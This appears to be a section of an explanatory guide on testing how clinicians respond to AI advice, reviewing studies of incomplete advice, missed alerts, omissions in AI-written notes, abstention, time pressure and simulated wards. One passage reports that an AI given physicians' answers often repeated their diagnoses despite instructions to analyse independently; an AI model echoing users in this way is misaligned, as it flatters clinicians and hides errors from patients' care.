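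Clinicians can also write incomplete plans when the AI's advice is complete. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they chose. Their plans scored higher with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but they often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. Adding all of its suggestions to their plans would have produced higher scores than either their plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone. A test of incomplete advice therefore needs to give some participants the same case with complete advice, to measure how often clinicians leave out an item even when it is included in the AI's advice.

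### When an expected alert does not appear

Lyell and colleagues tested the effect of a missing warning in an electronic prescribing experiment. Medical students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios without alerts and in 78% of those where the software failed to flag it. A pharmacist rated one of the nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

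In the scenarios without alerts, the researchers told students that no software was checking their prescriptions and advised them to use the drug reference. The 29-point difference therefore compares how students did when they knew they had no software with how they did when they believed it was working. The lack of an alert seems to have reassured them when they believed the software was working. Even so, they missed about half of the dangers when they knew that no software was checking, so telling clinicians what software doesn't check does not ensure that they catch it themselves.

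The experiment did not isolate the effect of the missing alert, because the same scenarios also contained a false alert about a safe drug. A student who had just dealt with that alert may have assumed the software had found the problem. A cleaner test would include scenarios in which the software is switched on but raises no alert.

The raw error rates can also be misleading. Students made more errors after the missing alert than after the false one, but even with no alerts at all they missed many dangers and rarely withheld the safe drug. Compared with no alerts, the false alert raised the error rate by about 57 percentage points, twice as much as the missing one.

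When the software failed to flag the danger, students missed it about as often in short scenarios as in long ones (79% with three drugs to prescribe, 75% with eight). Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two versions were too similar in difficulty, because error rates were also similar without alerts. Interrupting students with a dose calculation made no detectable difference either, perhaps because their half-finished orders stayed on the screen.

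### Facts missing from AI-written notes and summaries

A doctor who relies on an AI-written summary faces a similar problem before asking for advice, because they may never consider a fact that the summary leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors.

Clinicians often disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. In 24 of the summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission. But while at least one clinician considered 141 omissions meaningful, both did for only 71 of them. The expert panel should therefore agree that a fact is necessary before researchers leave it out of the AI advice in a test.

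Small simulations suggest that clinicians miss many such gaps. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements. This is some evidence that gaps are not always harder to spot, but four errors are too few for a firm comparison.

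In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to compare AI-written summaries with the source documents and highlight important content that was missing. In 38 reviews without help, the clinicians found an average of 50.4% of the omissions. They had the source beside them and knew to look for omissions, so clinicians doing ordinary work would probably find fewer.

In another 37 reviews, software flagged source sentences that the summary seemed to have left out. Together, the clinicians and the software identified 79.0% of omissions, with no increase in review time, but that figure includes flags the clinicians did not act on. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3% of omissions, and the improvement from 50.4% was not statistically significant. The 60.3% figure is the better measure of the flags' benefit, because flags that clinicians ignore do not help patients.

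A second AI cannot yet reliably detect omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of asking a language model to judge a note against the transcript of the consultation. The judges scored notes with added or altered content below an intact copy 79% to 94% of the time, but they did so for notes with a missing fact only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of notes with omissions. A clinician's initial answer may work like such a list, because they can check the AI's message against it.

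Fox and colleagues also found that omissions are hard to create. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Researchers who delete the invented woman's raised neck veins from the examination would need to check that the closing summary no longer mentions excess fluid.

Asking clinicians to rate notes from their own work is easier than planting omissions, but cannot replace it, because clinicians can report only the omissions they notice. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians rated 356 of 7,545 notes from a 2024 pilot, scoring omissions and other errors from 0 to 5 for potential harm. Researchers could use the same scale in a simulation. *From authoring to editing* (2026) argues that published evidence does not show that physicians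 are competent to review AI-written notes, or that they actually review them. The simulations by Biro and Bedi provide a little evidence about competence, but none about whether busy clinicians review the notes at all.

### When the AI openly withholds a prediction

When an AI openly abstains, clinicians know where they need to think for themselves, which seems to solve the problem of silent gaps. Developers usually estimate the benefits of abstention by combining answers that people and an AI gave separately. This assumes that clinicians respond to an abstention just as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in a study of 259 clinicians treating breathless patients.

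The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every AI prediction for the six patients who followed the three unaided cases, and 134 to see a version that withheld unreliable predictions. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. The AI could withhold its prediction for heart failure, for example, and still show those for pneumonia and COPD. Clinicians in this group had to confirm before continuing that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

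The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They chose 28 of the 135, and only about one in ten of those 28 was correct. A tool in clinical use would not have the diagnoses, so it would miss some of its errors and probably withhold more correct predictions. The study therefore tested abstention under favourable conditions.

The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions for which the AI was unreliable.

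| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions diagnosed in patients without them | 28% | 44% | 21% |

The unreliable predictions reduced treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points. Withholding them recovered five of those points, and the remaining difference from unaided accuracy was not statistically significant. It also brought unneeded treatments back to about the unaided level, but clinicians still failed to give 42% of needed treatments, a statistically significant increase from 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues argue that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

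The diagnostic results are more reassuring. Diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues had chosen as their main outcome before collecting data, returned almost to the unaided level. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The fixed order of the cases may also explain some of the missed treatments. A third group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have shown how many.

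Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why clinicians did not return to their unaided behaviour. One is that clinicians took an abstention to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. The other is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees pneumonia marked "likely" and no score for heart failure may settle on pneumonia.

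The diagnostic figures fit both explanations. Clinicians diagnosed the withheld conditions somewhat less often than they did without AI, both in patients who had them and in patients who did not. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having the AI abstain on all three conditions for some patients. With no other predictions on the screen, availability bias should have little effect, so if clinicians still missed more treatments, that would suggest they are reading the abstention as a "no". Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task in which the AI showed either everything or nothing. Abstention reduced the harm from inaccurate predictions in that experiment, which slightly favours availability bias, but the task was very different.

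The message itself may also make a case seem harder. Clinicians' average difficulty rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all the predictions and 1.27 when the AI abstained. The differences are small, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test them for significance.

The effects also seemed to differ between professions. Unreliable predictions reduced treatment accuracy by 18 points among the 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, compared with 10 points among the 191 physicians. Abstention recovered 13 points for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants but only two for the physicians. When the AI abstained, missed treatments rose about equally in both groups, by 10 and 11 points, so physicians' longer training did not seem to protect them from undertreating.

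Previous experience with clinical decision support tools seemed to matter more. When the AI abstained, missed treatments were 13 points above the unaided level among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but only two points above it among the 78 who had. Experience may teach clinicians what an abstention means. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, so the difference could have another cause. All these subgroup comparisons were exploratory, and the study was too small to test them formally. A hospital should not use them to decide who needs training.

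A hospital could more usefully test the wording of the message clinicians see when the AI withholds an answer. One group might see "The model defers to you on heart failure", another might see "No prediction for heart failure, which has not been ruled out", and a third might work without AI. If the group shown the second message misses no more treatments than the group without AI, the developer can fix much of the problem by rewording the message.

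## Time pressure and the moment when advice appears

A clinician who has time to open the invented woman's blood results can notice that the AI has left out her heart failure. On a busy shift, the same clinician may read the AI's message, find it reasonable and move on to the next patient. A test that gives everyone plenty of time could therefore make an AI look safer than it will be in clinical use. A clinician who has already written down a diagnosis may also treat the AI's advice differently from one who reads the advice first.

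### Time limits and felt pressure

A time limit restricts how long someone may take, while time pressure is the stress of having too little time. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) explain in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* that a limit creates pressure only if people feel they have to cope with it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, physicians had one hour for up to six cases, but the researchers told them to put quality before quantity. One group averaged between three and four cases and the other averaged four, so the limit may have reduced the number of cases they finished more than the care they took over each one.

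People can also feel rushed without a strict time limit. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review, describes an experiment in which researchers made some of 42 physicians feel that they were falling behind. Those physicians answered faster and less accurately than the others. Two other studies did not find the same result. In one of them, researchers gave doctors less time and asked them to imagine working quickly in an emergency department, which may be a weaker way to create pressure.

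The table compares four methods, using the invented woman as an example.

| Method | What happens | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | The clinician has 90 seconds to enter a plan | Every clinician gets the same time | Few wards put a clock on a single patient |
| Queue | She is one of eight patients to treat in 20 minutes | Clinicians have to divide their time, as on a real shift | Time per patient varies between clinicians |
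| Interruptions | A nurse asks about another patient while the clinician reads the X-ray | Interruptions are common at work | They may slow clinicians down without making them feel rushed |
| Deteriorating patient | Her oxygen saturation falls from 89% to 84% while the clinician decides | The urgency comes from the patient | The fall is also clinical information and may change the right answer |

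Researchers can deal with the last weakness by showing both groups the same deterioration at different speeds. The expert panel then has to check that the reference answer is still correct at the lower oxygen level.

In three experiments, medical residents who were interrupted diagnosed cases about as accurately as those who were not (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022, *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*). The first experiment, with 42 residents, used word puzzles as interruptions. The second, with 78, used realistic requests from colleagues, and the third, with 30, added time pressure. Interrupted residents took longer in all three, but the difference was statistically significant only with the realistic requests. None of the residents had an AI, so the experiments don't show whether interruptions make clinicians rely on its advice.

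A test can combine a countdown with a queue. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), members of the public chose medicines for a series of sick aliens by solving logic puzzles. One timer showed how much of the session was left, and another added pressure to finish each puzzle.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks that alternated between timed and untimed. Once they had worked under time pressure, their behaviour stayed much the same after the timer was removed. For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore assigned each of 316 people to work with or without time pressure throughout. Separate groups are probably the safer design for testing clinicians too, although they require more participants.

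### Setting the limit and checking that it works

A pilot can show how long clinicians take without a time limit. Van der Vegt and colleagues set limits of three, six and nine minutes, based on an earlier study in which people needed an average of 6.1 minutes (standard deviation 3.1) to answer a clinical question. If answer times follow a bell curve, these limits are too short for 84%, 50% and 16% of questions.

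Answer times often do not follow a bell curve, however, because a few people take much longer than the rest. When the participants in the same study answered from their own knowledge, they took 34 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30. One standard deviation below the average is four seconds, but the fastest answer took seven.

Percentiles avoid this problem. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, where physicians worked without time pressure, the median decision took 106 seconds and the middle half took between 73 and 159 seconds. A limit of 159 seconds would have cut off about a quarter of those decisions, and a limit of 73 seconds about three quarters. The stricter limit might leave too little time to read the case, and the test would then mostly measure reading speed. The pilot should also time clinicians with the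 AI's advice on the screen, because reading it takes time away from the chart.

Researchers then need to check that the time limit created pressure. Van der Vegt and colleagues asked participants after every question whether they had had enough time, on a scale from "not nearly enough" to "much more than enough", and how much stress they had felt. Software can also record how often the clock ran out and how many test results each clinician opened. A fall in accuracy among clinicians without advice is another sign that the limit had an effect.

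A fall in accuracy under a time limit is hard to interpret if the timed cases were also harder. *The PERFORM Study* reports that residents in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a limit and 49.6% with one. But language models also scored 76.9% on the untimed questions and 67.5% on the timed ones, which suggests that the timed questions were harder. Scaling up the residents' timed score by the ratio of the models' two scores gives the study's adjusted figure of 56.5% and reduces the residents' loss from about 24 percentage points to 17. Researchers can avoid this adjustment by rotating the time limit across cases, as they do with the advice.

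### What time pressure does to the use of advice

Time pressure can reduce how much people benefit from a useful tool. In the study by van der Vegt and colleagues, 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and eight nurses answered 16 clinical questions, first from their own knowledge and then with a search engine for medical literature. The share of correct answers rose from 36% to 65% under low time pressure, but only from 31% to 41% under high time pressure. Participants under high pressure also changed more correct answers to wrong ones and fewer wrong answers to correct ones.

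The method section defines high and low pressure by how rushed participants said they felt, not by their time limit. If the researchers grouped the results the same way, hard questions could have made people both feel rushed and answer wrongly. The unaided scores differed by only five points, so difficulty probably does not explain most of the gap. A safer analysis would compare the randomly assigned time limits and use the ratings only to confirm that people felt more rushed under the shorter ones. The study tested a search engine, which gives people documents to read, whereas an AI adviser gives them an answer they can accept in seconds.

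*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure and AI advice together affect medical experts. The study asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimates. In each round, a 10-second countdown appeared on the screen for half of the images. The AI was a working system that made its own mistakes, and it was highly accurate on about half of the images.

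To identify harmful switches, the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
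| Average error on all images, without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error on all images, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

The increase in reliance, measured with a variant of the weight of advice, was statistically significant and is the best-supported result about advice. It suggests that the countdown moved experts closer to the AI's number without making more of them cross the 25% line. That isn't necessarily harmful, since moving closer to the AI improves an estimate when the AI is more accurate than the expert. The experts made smaller errors with the AI than without it, with or without the countdown.

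The larger error in harmful switches is much less certain. Rosbach and colleagues had only 19 such cases in each condition and reported the figures without a significance test. The errors also varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, so a difference of eight points could easily be chance. The researchers acknowledge that, with so few harmful switches, they may also have missed a real change in how often these switches occur.

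Some of the switches may also reflect ordinary variation between two readings two weeks apart, since a change from 24% to 27% is enough to cross the threshold. The 7% is a share of all aided assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate must have been higher among cases where a harmful switch was possible.

Rosbach and colleagues doubt that their countdown reproduced the time pressure of real work, which comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than from a time limit on each image. They chose a countdown because they could control it in an online study. A queue of images would be closer to pathologists' work and would let them decide which images to spend more time on.

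A study outside medicine shows why a rise in changed answers needs careful interpretation. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again.

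Participants changed 17.7% of their answers after two seconds of viewing and 14.8% after 10 seconds. But their initial answers were also less accurate after two seconds, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. They could have changed more answers for this reason alone, without being more likely to change an answer when the system disagreed. To separate the two effects, researchers need to report how often people change their answer when the advice contradicts it, as well as how often they change it overall.

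Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in harm from the system's errors under time pressure. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after 10. This pattern is consistent with greater harm under time pressure, but each participant saw only two errors at each viewing time, which is too few to be sure.

The participants could also take as long as they liked to consider the system's answer, because the time limit applied only to the photographs. In the pathology study, the countdown covered the experts' whole judgment. This difference may matter. Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure could raise or lower reliance on AI, depending on the task and which stage of the decision had the limit. A test should therefore limit the stage for which clinicians have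 little time at work. A radiologist with a long worklist may have little time to look at the scan, while an emergency doctor may have already seen the patient and have only seconds to read the AI's message.

### Answering before or after the AI

Researchers need the clinician's initial answer to tell whether the advice conflicted with it, but asking for that answer may change the behaviour they want to measure. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to answer first. They also cite a concern that experts who have already put effort into a case pay less attention to good advice.

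Showing the advice first avoids this problem and matches tools that display a result as soon as the clinician opens the record. But researchers then don't learn the clinician's first impression, so they can't tell whether the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one or the clinician would have made the same mistake anyway.

The timing of advice may matter more under time pressure. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, participants under time pressure over-relied more on advice that appeared before they had answered, and they answered faster with it than in the other conditions. The researchers did not see this in participants without time pressure. One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information. People who start from the AI's answer need time and effort to move away from it, and they may not get far enough before a deadline.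 The participants were solving puzzles about aliens, so clinicians with years of training might behave differently.

The trial by Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the AI's opinion before answering with physicians who answered before seeing it. The 27 who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and the 43 who answered first scored 82%. The estimated difference of 3.0 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

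Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. This result is less certain than the interval indicates because the researchers used a test that treats every case as independent, although each physician contributed several. They also randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians rather than individuals.

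The two groups also received different advice. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 29 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's own diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matching cases where the AI had not seen a physician's answer, its list included all three of another physician's diagnoses 3% of the time.

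If the AI receives the clinician's initial answer, it may repeat that answer and be less likely to correct it. This may explain part of the advantage of seeing the AI's advice first. It also complicates simulation tests, because the clinician's answer can change the advice under test. Researchers who want to compare advice given before and after the initial answer should prepare the advice beforehand or withhold the answer from the AI. If the real tool receives the clinician's notes, they should also test a version that receives the answer, since that is how clinicians will use it.

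The dermatology experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 tested the timing of AI advice together with explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, gives the details. Each of 153 primary care physicians diagnosed 12 skin conditions from photographs. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four displays: the AI's prediction alone, or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by a language model. They also assigned some physicians to answer, see the AI's output and answer again, and the others to answer with the output on the screen, then reconsider after it had disappeared. Everyone made two decisions on each case, so neither order had the advantage of a second chance to think.

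Final accuracy did not differ significantly between physicians who saw the AI first and those who did not. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. Physicians who saw the AI first were more often "deferential", meaning they got every case wrong when the AI was wrong. The increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so that increase amounts to three or four physicians.

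The definition of deference is also a poor fit for such a difficult task. Without AI, the physicians' top diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and each physician saw the AI get about two or three cases wrong. If a physician ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of those cases, the chance of getting them all wrong would be 78% with two cases (0.885²) and 69% with three (0.885³). Most physicians who ignored the AI would therefore count as deferential.

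The low unaided score also weakens the more reassuring result, that wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this result to the physicians' expertise, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Wrong advice could have lowered accuracy more on easier cases.

The published abstract is more cautious about order than the earlier one. The earlier abstract states that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, which Stanford reproduces, states only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Zewe suggests making users give their own hypothesis before they see the AI's answer. This is a sensible precaution, but the experiment is weak evidence that physicians need it.

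The two studies are compatible. If seeing the AI's advice first makes physicians follow it more, they should do better when it is usually right, as it was in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and worse on the cases it gets wrong. An average over all cases can hide both effects, so studies that compare showing the advice first or second need separate results for correct and misleading advice.

A hospital can get the benefits of both orders by randomly assigning clinicians either to answer before seeing the AI's advice or to see the advice first. The answer-first group's initial answers show how often clinicians get each case right without advice, and random assignment makes this a fair baseline for the advice-first group. If 60% of the answer-first group are right before seeing any advice and only 40% of the advice-first group are right after misleading advice, the advice lowered accuracy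 by about 20 percentage points, although nobody can tell which clinicians it misled.

### Crossing time pressure with the type of advice

Researchers have to vary time pressure and advice in the same test to find out whether time pressure makes an AI more dangerous. They could randomly assign half of the clinicians to work with a queue and a time limit, and the other half to work without either. Every clinician would see some cases with correct advice, some with misleading advice, some with incomplete advice and some with none, and the types of advice would rotate across the cases. The advice would appear at the same point as in the real tool. If clinicians give an initial answer before seeing the advice, each stage needs its own time limit, because otherwise someone could spend all the time on the initial answer and have none left to consider the advice.

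The invented results below give the share of cases that clinicians get right.

| Advice | Without pressure | With pressure | Effect of the advice without pressure | Effect of the advice with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% | – | – |
| Correct | 80% | 78% | +15 points | +23 points |
| Misleading | 50% | 30% | −15 points | −25 points |
| Incomplete | 55% | 40% | −10 points | −15 points |

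Under time pressure, accuracy drops by 20 points among clinicians given misleading advice and by 10 points among those given no advice. The 10-point difference is the interaction between time pressure and misleading advice, which is the extra harm that wrong advice does when clinicians are short of time. The purpose of the design is to measure this extra harm, which requires a comparison group without advice.

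In the row for correct advice, the benefit also grows under time pressure, from 15 points to 23, which suggests that hurried clinicians rely on the AI more whether it is right or wrong. If the AI gave correct advice on 90% of cases and misleading advice on the rest, clinicians under pressure would get about 73% right with it and 55% without it. The AI would help most on the busiest shifts, but each of its mistakes would also do the most harm then. If pressure increased the harm but not the benefit, clinicians would be getting worse at telling good advice from bad, and a more accurate AI would only partly solve the problem.

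Measuring an interaction takes about four times as many answers as comparing two groups with the same precision, because the calculation combines four averages, each from a quarter of the answers. A hospital with few available clinicians could drop incomplete advice from the timed part of the test and use those cases for misleading advice, correct advice and no advice.

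## Online cases, simulated wards and live AI

Most of the studies described so far showed clinicians a case on a screen and asked for an answer. Such tests are cheap and easy to control, but they include the findings in the case description. For example, clinicians read that the invented 74-year-old woman has swollen ankles. In a simulated ward, which has a mannequin, monitors, charts and actors, they have to examine her to find out, and a colleague in the room may argue about the AI's advice.

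A group at Imperial College London has tested the same decision on screen and in a simulated ward, where cases took longer and the study collected fewer decisions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis on a computer. Each doctor handled 16 cases at about 80 seconds a case, and could take part by video call. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, brought 38 doctors into a simulated ward, where each treated six patients. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. The on-screen study produced 1,376 decisions, including 344 on practice cases, and the ward study produced 228.

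Other tests fall between these two. In *Designing and testing clinical simulations of an early warning system*, Kang, Rossetti and colleagues put a mock patient record on laptops and tablets so that they could run sessions wherever nurses were free. Seventeen nurses used it in 2020 to try a tool that marks patients green, yellow or red by their risk of getting worse. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Madrid hold spoken consultations from home with patients played by an AI. The patients were instructed only to answer questions, so the doctors had to ask the right ones.

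| Setting | What clinicians can do | Size of the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases on screen | Read the findings and choose a treatment | 86 doctors, 16 cases each | Nothing to examine and nobody to ask |
| Spoken consultations online | Question a patient and request an examination | 13 doctors, 20 consultations each | The simulated patient can slip out of its role |
| Mock record on a tablet | Open charts and see the tool where it will appear | 17 nurses, one patient at two points in time | Programmers and designers have to build it |
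| Simulated ward | Examine a mannequin, read a monitor and chart, talk to a nurse | 38 doctors, six patients each | Doctors have to travel, and each sees few cases |

Even remote sessions cost money. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025), in the preprint of the GPT-4 trial described earlier, offered residents $100 and senior physicians $199 for one hour online. For 39 residents and 31 seniors, that comes to about $10,000, or $40 for each of the 254 completed cases. A simulated ward adds the cost of the room, equipment and staff. Written cases yield the most judgments per clinician. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 2026) had 68 clinicians, most of them nurses, judge 21 cases each, which produced 1,428 judgments.

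It is less clear how much the setting changes what clinicians do. The two Imperial studies cannot settle this because the advice differed too. The doctors working on screen saw a working system's recommendations, while those in the simulated ward saw invented ones, some of them dangerous. A hospital could find out by running two or three of the same cases, with the same advice, in both settings. Until someone does this, it is sensible to use written cases to estimate how often clinicians follow wrong advice, and the simulated ward to observe behaviour that written cases leave out, such as whether clinicians go back to the patient or give in to a colleague.

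### Inside the Imperial sepsis study

Each physician entered a room with a mannequin in a bed, a monitor with working alarms, a paper chart, a handover note and a nurse. A member of the research team played the nurse for every physician and gave only standard replies. The physician assessed the patient and prescribed the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves.

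A large screen beside the bed then showed the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, such as the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. The physician said how much they agreed with the AI and answered the questions about doses, confidence and help again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them to the patient automatically. This question separates doses the physician simply would not have chosen from those they consider dangerous.

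Festor and colleagues wrote the advice themselves rather than using an AI. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for far too much or too little of one or both drugs. In one unsafe case, the supposed AI advice was a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

### Why 92% and 29% are not comparable

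Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract reports that clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. This comparison is more flattering because the 92% includes physicians who asked for senior help but would not have stopped the unsafe advice, while the 29% includes only those who would have stopped the safe advice. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

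| | Unsafe advice (76 decisions) | Safe advice (152 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 63 (83%) | 44 (29%) |
| Would stop it or had asked for help | 70 (92%) | Not reported, but between 36% and 65% |

The last cell gives a range because physicians stopped 29% of safe recommendations and asked for help after 36%, and the two responses may overlap. The combined figure is 36% if physicians asked for help every time they stopped safe advice, and 65% if they never did both. The fair comparison is therefore 83% with 29%, or 92% with a figure between 36% and 65%.

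Counting a request for help as a rejection assumes that the senior colleague would have caught the error. That is reasonable but not certain, since senior physicians in the study failed to stop about one in six unsafe recommendations. If seniors had caught five-sixths of the seven recommendations that reached them only through a request for help, the total stopped would have been about 90%, so the assumption makes little difference here. In six of the 76 cases, the physician neither stopped the unsafe advice nor asked anyone about it.

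The 29% is also an imperfect measure of under-reliance because there is no agreed correct dose for sepsis. Physicians given the same information prescribed very different doses before they saw any advice, so a physician who stopped a "safe" recommendation may have had a good reason.

A physician can stop the AI and still be influenced by its advice. Physicians changed at least one dose after 46% of all recommendations. On average, they changed the noradrenaline dose by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from what physicians had in mind, so moving even a small part of the way toward them meant a large change. These averages include physicians who accepted the advice, so researchers who repeat the study should report the change separately for those who said they would stop the AI.

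### Asking for help and giving in to the nurse

Physicians wanted senior help in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice. This rose to 57% after unsafe advice and fell to 36% after safe advice, although the fall was not statistically significant. Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for help 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. When these requests are counted, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. The juniors' safety therefore depended more on having someone to ask, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may suit junior staff only where senior help is available.

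In the simulation, the physician could ask for help just by saying yes, and no senior colleague came. In practice, asking for help at three in the morning can mean waking someone. A ward simulation could make the choice more realistic by having the physician telephone an actor who takes several minutes to answer.

After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe dose, but the nurse persuaded them to accept it. With only two changes, the true rate of changed decisions could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%. The nurse was also a stranger reading from a script, and a junior doctor might find it harder to resist an experienced nurse they work with every day.

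Written cases almost never include this kind of pressure, although much of medicine is teamwork. A fuller test would have the nurse question safe advice too, to show whether colleagues help physicians tell good advice from bad or just push them toward what the colleagues prefer.

### Where physicians looked

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had physicians wear glasses that recorded their eye movements. The equipment worked for only half of them. The researchers counted fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 704 fixations when the advice was safe and 962 when it was unsafe, an increase of 37%.

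However, physicians did not pay significantly more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, and they did not look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin significantly more often. They seem to have recognised extreme doses from what they already knew, without investigating why the AI had recommended them.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but a study of 19 physicians was too small to distinguish this 25% difference from chance. Each patient's explanations were also the same for safe and unsafe advice, so reading them more closely would not have revealed reasoning specific to the unsafe dose. A better test would give some physicians an explanation that visibly fails to support the dose.

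The gaze data show why researchers should not rely on physicians' opinions alone. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each kind of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

### What the ward left out

Extreme doses are easier to spot than borderline ones, which probably explains much of the contrast with the mammography study, where even very experienced readers misread most of the mammograms that came with misleading suggestions. A dose 30% too high would be a harder test, but an expert panel would struggle to agree that it was wrong.

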